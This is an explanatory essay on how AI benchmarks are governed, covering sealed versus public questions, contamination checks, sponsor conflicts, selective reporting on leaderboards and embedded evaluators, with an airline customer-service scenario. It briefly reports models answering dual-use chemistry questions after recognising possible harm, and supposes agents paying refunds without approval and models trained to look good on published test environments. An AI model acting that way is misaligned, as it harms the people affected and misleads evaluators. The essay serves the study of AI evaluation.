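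A government institute may also need outside help to write the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation software, developed the set with NIST's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and released it in October 2026. The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

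Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. More usefully, Scale found that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. A model that misses the danger needs a different fix from one that recognises it and answers anyway, and an accuracy score doesn't show which problem a model has. Higher accuracy may not even be better here, since correct answers help both chemists and people trying to poison someone.

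Scale has a commercial interest in this work. Its head of policy told FedScoop that it could easily build such tests "over and over again" for the government. Scale has also sold training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. The questions may be excellent, but outsiders can't check them while they are private. An independent chemist could resolve much of the doubt by reading a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publishing the error rate.

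Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, proposed a much more open arrangement in 2026. Outsiders could examine the transcripts, the rules that automatic judges follow and the models' simulated environments. A psychologist who thinks that a judge misreads conversations with distressed users could rewrite its rule and apply the new version to the same transcripts. Someone else could apply the old rule in a new environment, or measure a behaviour that the original testers hadn't thought of.

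This would suit diagnosis well, but it offers little protection against contamination. A developer could train a model to behave well in the published environments, and its transcripts would then look reassuring. Someone would also have to sort good corrections from bad ones, which takes time and money.

The airlines could combine the two approaches by writing 800 questions, publishing a random half and sealing the rest. Outsiders would look for mistakes in the public half, and the error rate they found would be a fair estimate for the sealed half. The sealed half would also help reveal contamination. If a model fails 18% of the public questions and 30% of the sealed ones, the difference is 12 points with a 95% margin of about 6, so the model has probably seen some of the public questions. The airlines could check this with an open baseline model whose training data contains neither half.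 If it fails both halves equally often, the sealed questions are probably no harder.

Keeping questions sealed is difficult because a commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the tester has to send the questions there and the developer could record them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both evaluators' test items and developers' systems need protection. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces research with a non-profit on software to keep the data, the model or the benchmark confidential during testing. Without such software, a holder has to either rely on a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions or stop treating each question as sealed after using it.

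### A sponsor that also competes

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a research organisation. OpenAI paid for the original problems and could see most of them with their solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that it was withholding some solutions from OpenAI.

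There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it, for example by choosing the model version that does best on similar problems. Readers who didn't know OpenAI had access couldn't account for this. Epoch could have avoided much of the trouble by disclosing the arrangement at the start and reporting separate scores for the problems that OpenAI had and hadn't seen.

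In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. The correction came more than a year and a half after launch. Secrecy probably contributed to the delay, since few outsiders could check the answers.

Openness helps only if somebody acts on what outsiders find. Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge released in January 2025, are public. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) cites a July 2025 review of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. For about 29% of them, the reviewers found published research that contradicted the answer. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 model announcements came after the review. Baack and colleagues conclude that such criticism has little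 effect on a benchmark's popularity. Their evidence is fairly weak, because developers might have used the exam even more without the review.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also mislead readers with correct scores by publishing only the best ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies privately test unreleased models, and Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

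Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 10 points too high, purely by luck. A reader who sees only that score cannot know this.

The platform replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't just report their highest test result. It also said that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another submits more models. The first point answers part of the criticism, because the 10 points of luck disappear if the site collects new votes after release. But if the 27 versions really differ, the company can still pick the one whose style voters like best, and a smaller competitor may not be able to afford so many attempts. The rule also failed with Llama 4, when Meta promoted the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation that differed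 from the model it released.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received 29.7%. In one experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test. A language model judged that test, so the result doesn't show how much the training would change human voters' preferences. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but the count of private versions doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

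Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention. Baack and colleagues collected 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks in the announcements. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A buyer comparing two models may therefore find few scores that both developers have published.

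Thirty-six of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that used them on its own models. Such a developer knows its models' weaknesses and may build a very good test, but it can also choose a subject that suits its models. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents.

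None of the 231 benchmarks measured bias or safety. But Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, and developers usually put bias and safety results in separate technical documents. The study therefore shows what companies advertise, which may differ a lot from what they test.

Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic used all 500 for several models and averaged over 5 attempts for some releases and 25 for another. Leaving out 23 problems can change the score, whereas averaging over more attempts only makes it more precise.

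### Making rankings less rewarding

Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, argue that leaderboards encourage developers to pick favourable results and train for the test. The holder of a diagnostic benchmark can't stop others from ranking its results, but can make a high rank less valuable and harder to manipulate. Some of the available measures for doing this are better supported than others.

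| Measure | Evidence so far | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| New items in each round | CASP has used new protein targets since 1994 | How to compare one round with the next |
| Failure profile above the total | Breakdowns have exposed failures that totals hid | Whether buyers and developers act on them |
| Public record of all submissions | Singh and colleagues found many unpublished tests | Whether a record would change what developers submit |
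| Private feedback, then publication | Mainly a proposal | Whether developers would accept it |

Of these, new items have the best support, and CASP's independent assessors add another safeguard. To keep rounds comparable, the airlines could replace only a quarter of their questions each year, so every question lasts four years. They would compare this year's models with last year's on the questions that stayed, and run several frozen models on the new questions to see whether those are harder.

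A record of submissions should show how many versions each company tested, when it tested them and which it withdrew. If a published score carries the note "best of 27 versions", readers can discount it. The record doesn't need to include every unreleased model's score, which a company might refuse to disclose for fear of revealing its plans. It also won't show tests that a company runs on its own copy of the questions, so it works best with sealed items.

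The holder might first send a developer its model's failure profile privately and allow 30 days to repair the model and report errors in the test. This delay would give the developer time to fix a dangerous failure before others could exploit it. The holder would then publish the original profile with the developer's objections and any later result. The developer would have to accept these terms before submitting a model, so that it could not withdraw after a bad result.

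Removing all comparisons could discourage developers from taking part, because the chance to beat competitors attracts them to a test. NIST evidently expects competition to draw developers to AITE, and CASP combines ranking with diagnosis. It is probably better to make the profile at least as prominent as the ranking and to make selective testing visible.

### Why access to a developer is not enough

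In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations. Such access could help a lot with diagnosis, because a test through a public interface can't show which training stage introduced a failure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get too little access, information and time to test rigorously.

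But access proves nothing by itself, as Brookings notes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts at a company and finds no unauthorised refunds. If the company selected the transcripts, the result is weak evidence about the others. If the evaluator may publish only with the company's approval, readers can't tell how many worse results the company has blocked.

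Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. For example, a company might claim that its agent pays large refunds without approval in fewer than 1% of cases. The evaluator could decide in advance which result would count against the claim, then draw a random sample of runs and publish the outcome. Apollo adds that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

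Evaluators also need rules that protect their independence. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that AI companies not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with those organisations, or make any payment to them that depends on the findings. Scale, in which Meta has a 49% stake, would struggle to meet those conditions if they applied to benchmark builders. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. These recommendations are sensible, but many of their supporters work on evaluations and could benefit if demand for evaluations grew.

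### What to share and what to keep local

Even an honest, independent test may not fit a particular user's needs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that making results informative outside the tested settings is "very difficult". For the airline, a low failure rate on another company's refund policy is only weak evidence about the failure rate on its own policy.

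NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August and accepted comments until 6 October. The draft complements AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) sets out the method's four stages. The airline would first state what it needs to know, such as how often Model B makes a promise that costs money. It would then choose measurements and build the tests, run them, and work out what the results do and don't support. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations become good at proving they completed an assessment without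 showing that they assessed the right risk.

Whoever designs a local test can leave out the conditions in which the product fails. A vendor could give the airline a customised assessment with no bereavement questions and report an excellent result. Ten airlines with separate tests would also have trouble telling whether they had all found the same failure. They would do better to share the measuring methods and keep whatever depends on each airline's customers and policies local.

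| Shared by all the airlines | Decided by each airline |
|---|---|
| Definitions of failure modes | Questions about its own policies |
| Harness and transcript format | Languages and mix of customers |
| Frozen baseline models and planted-fault models | Weights for mild and severe errors |
| Rules for uncertainty and for recording submissions | Highest acceptable failure rate |
| A short core set of questions | Further tests after complaints |

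The core set would let the airlines compare models and notice when a local test gives a surprisingly good result. If Model B fails 30% of the core questions about exceptions but none of an airline's own, the airline may have an unusually clear policy, or its questions may be too easy. Comparing the two sets of questions would help the airline decide which.

### Appeals and retirement

Appeals are harder with sealed items, because a developer can't point out errors in an answer key it has never seen. It can still object that a result looks implausible, for instance if its model fails 90% of one group of questions and passes nearly all similar public ones. The holder should then have independent reviewers read that group, along with a random sample of other items. Without the random sample, companies that complain often would get more of their false failures corrected than companies that don't.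 The holder can repair faulty items by the same procedure as for a public benchmark.

Someone other than a test's builder should decide when to retire it, since the builder gains from its continued use. The airlines could agree in advance to replace a section if reviewers find more than 5% of its answer keys wrong, or if the best models pass nearly all of it. A growing gap between results on public and sealed questions is a reason to retire the public ones. Even an accurate section may become obsolete as soon as an airline changes its policy.

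When the holder retires sealed questions, it should usually publish them with the answer keys and as many of the old transcripts as its agreements allow. Outsiders could then check results they previously had to take on trust, and the questions would no longer be worth memorising. DualChem might need an exception, because its questions and answers could remain dangerous long after they stop being a useful test.
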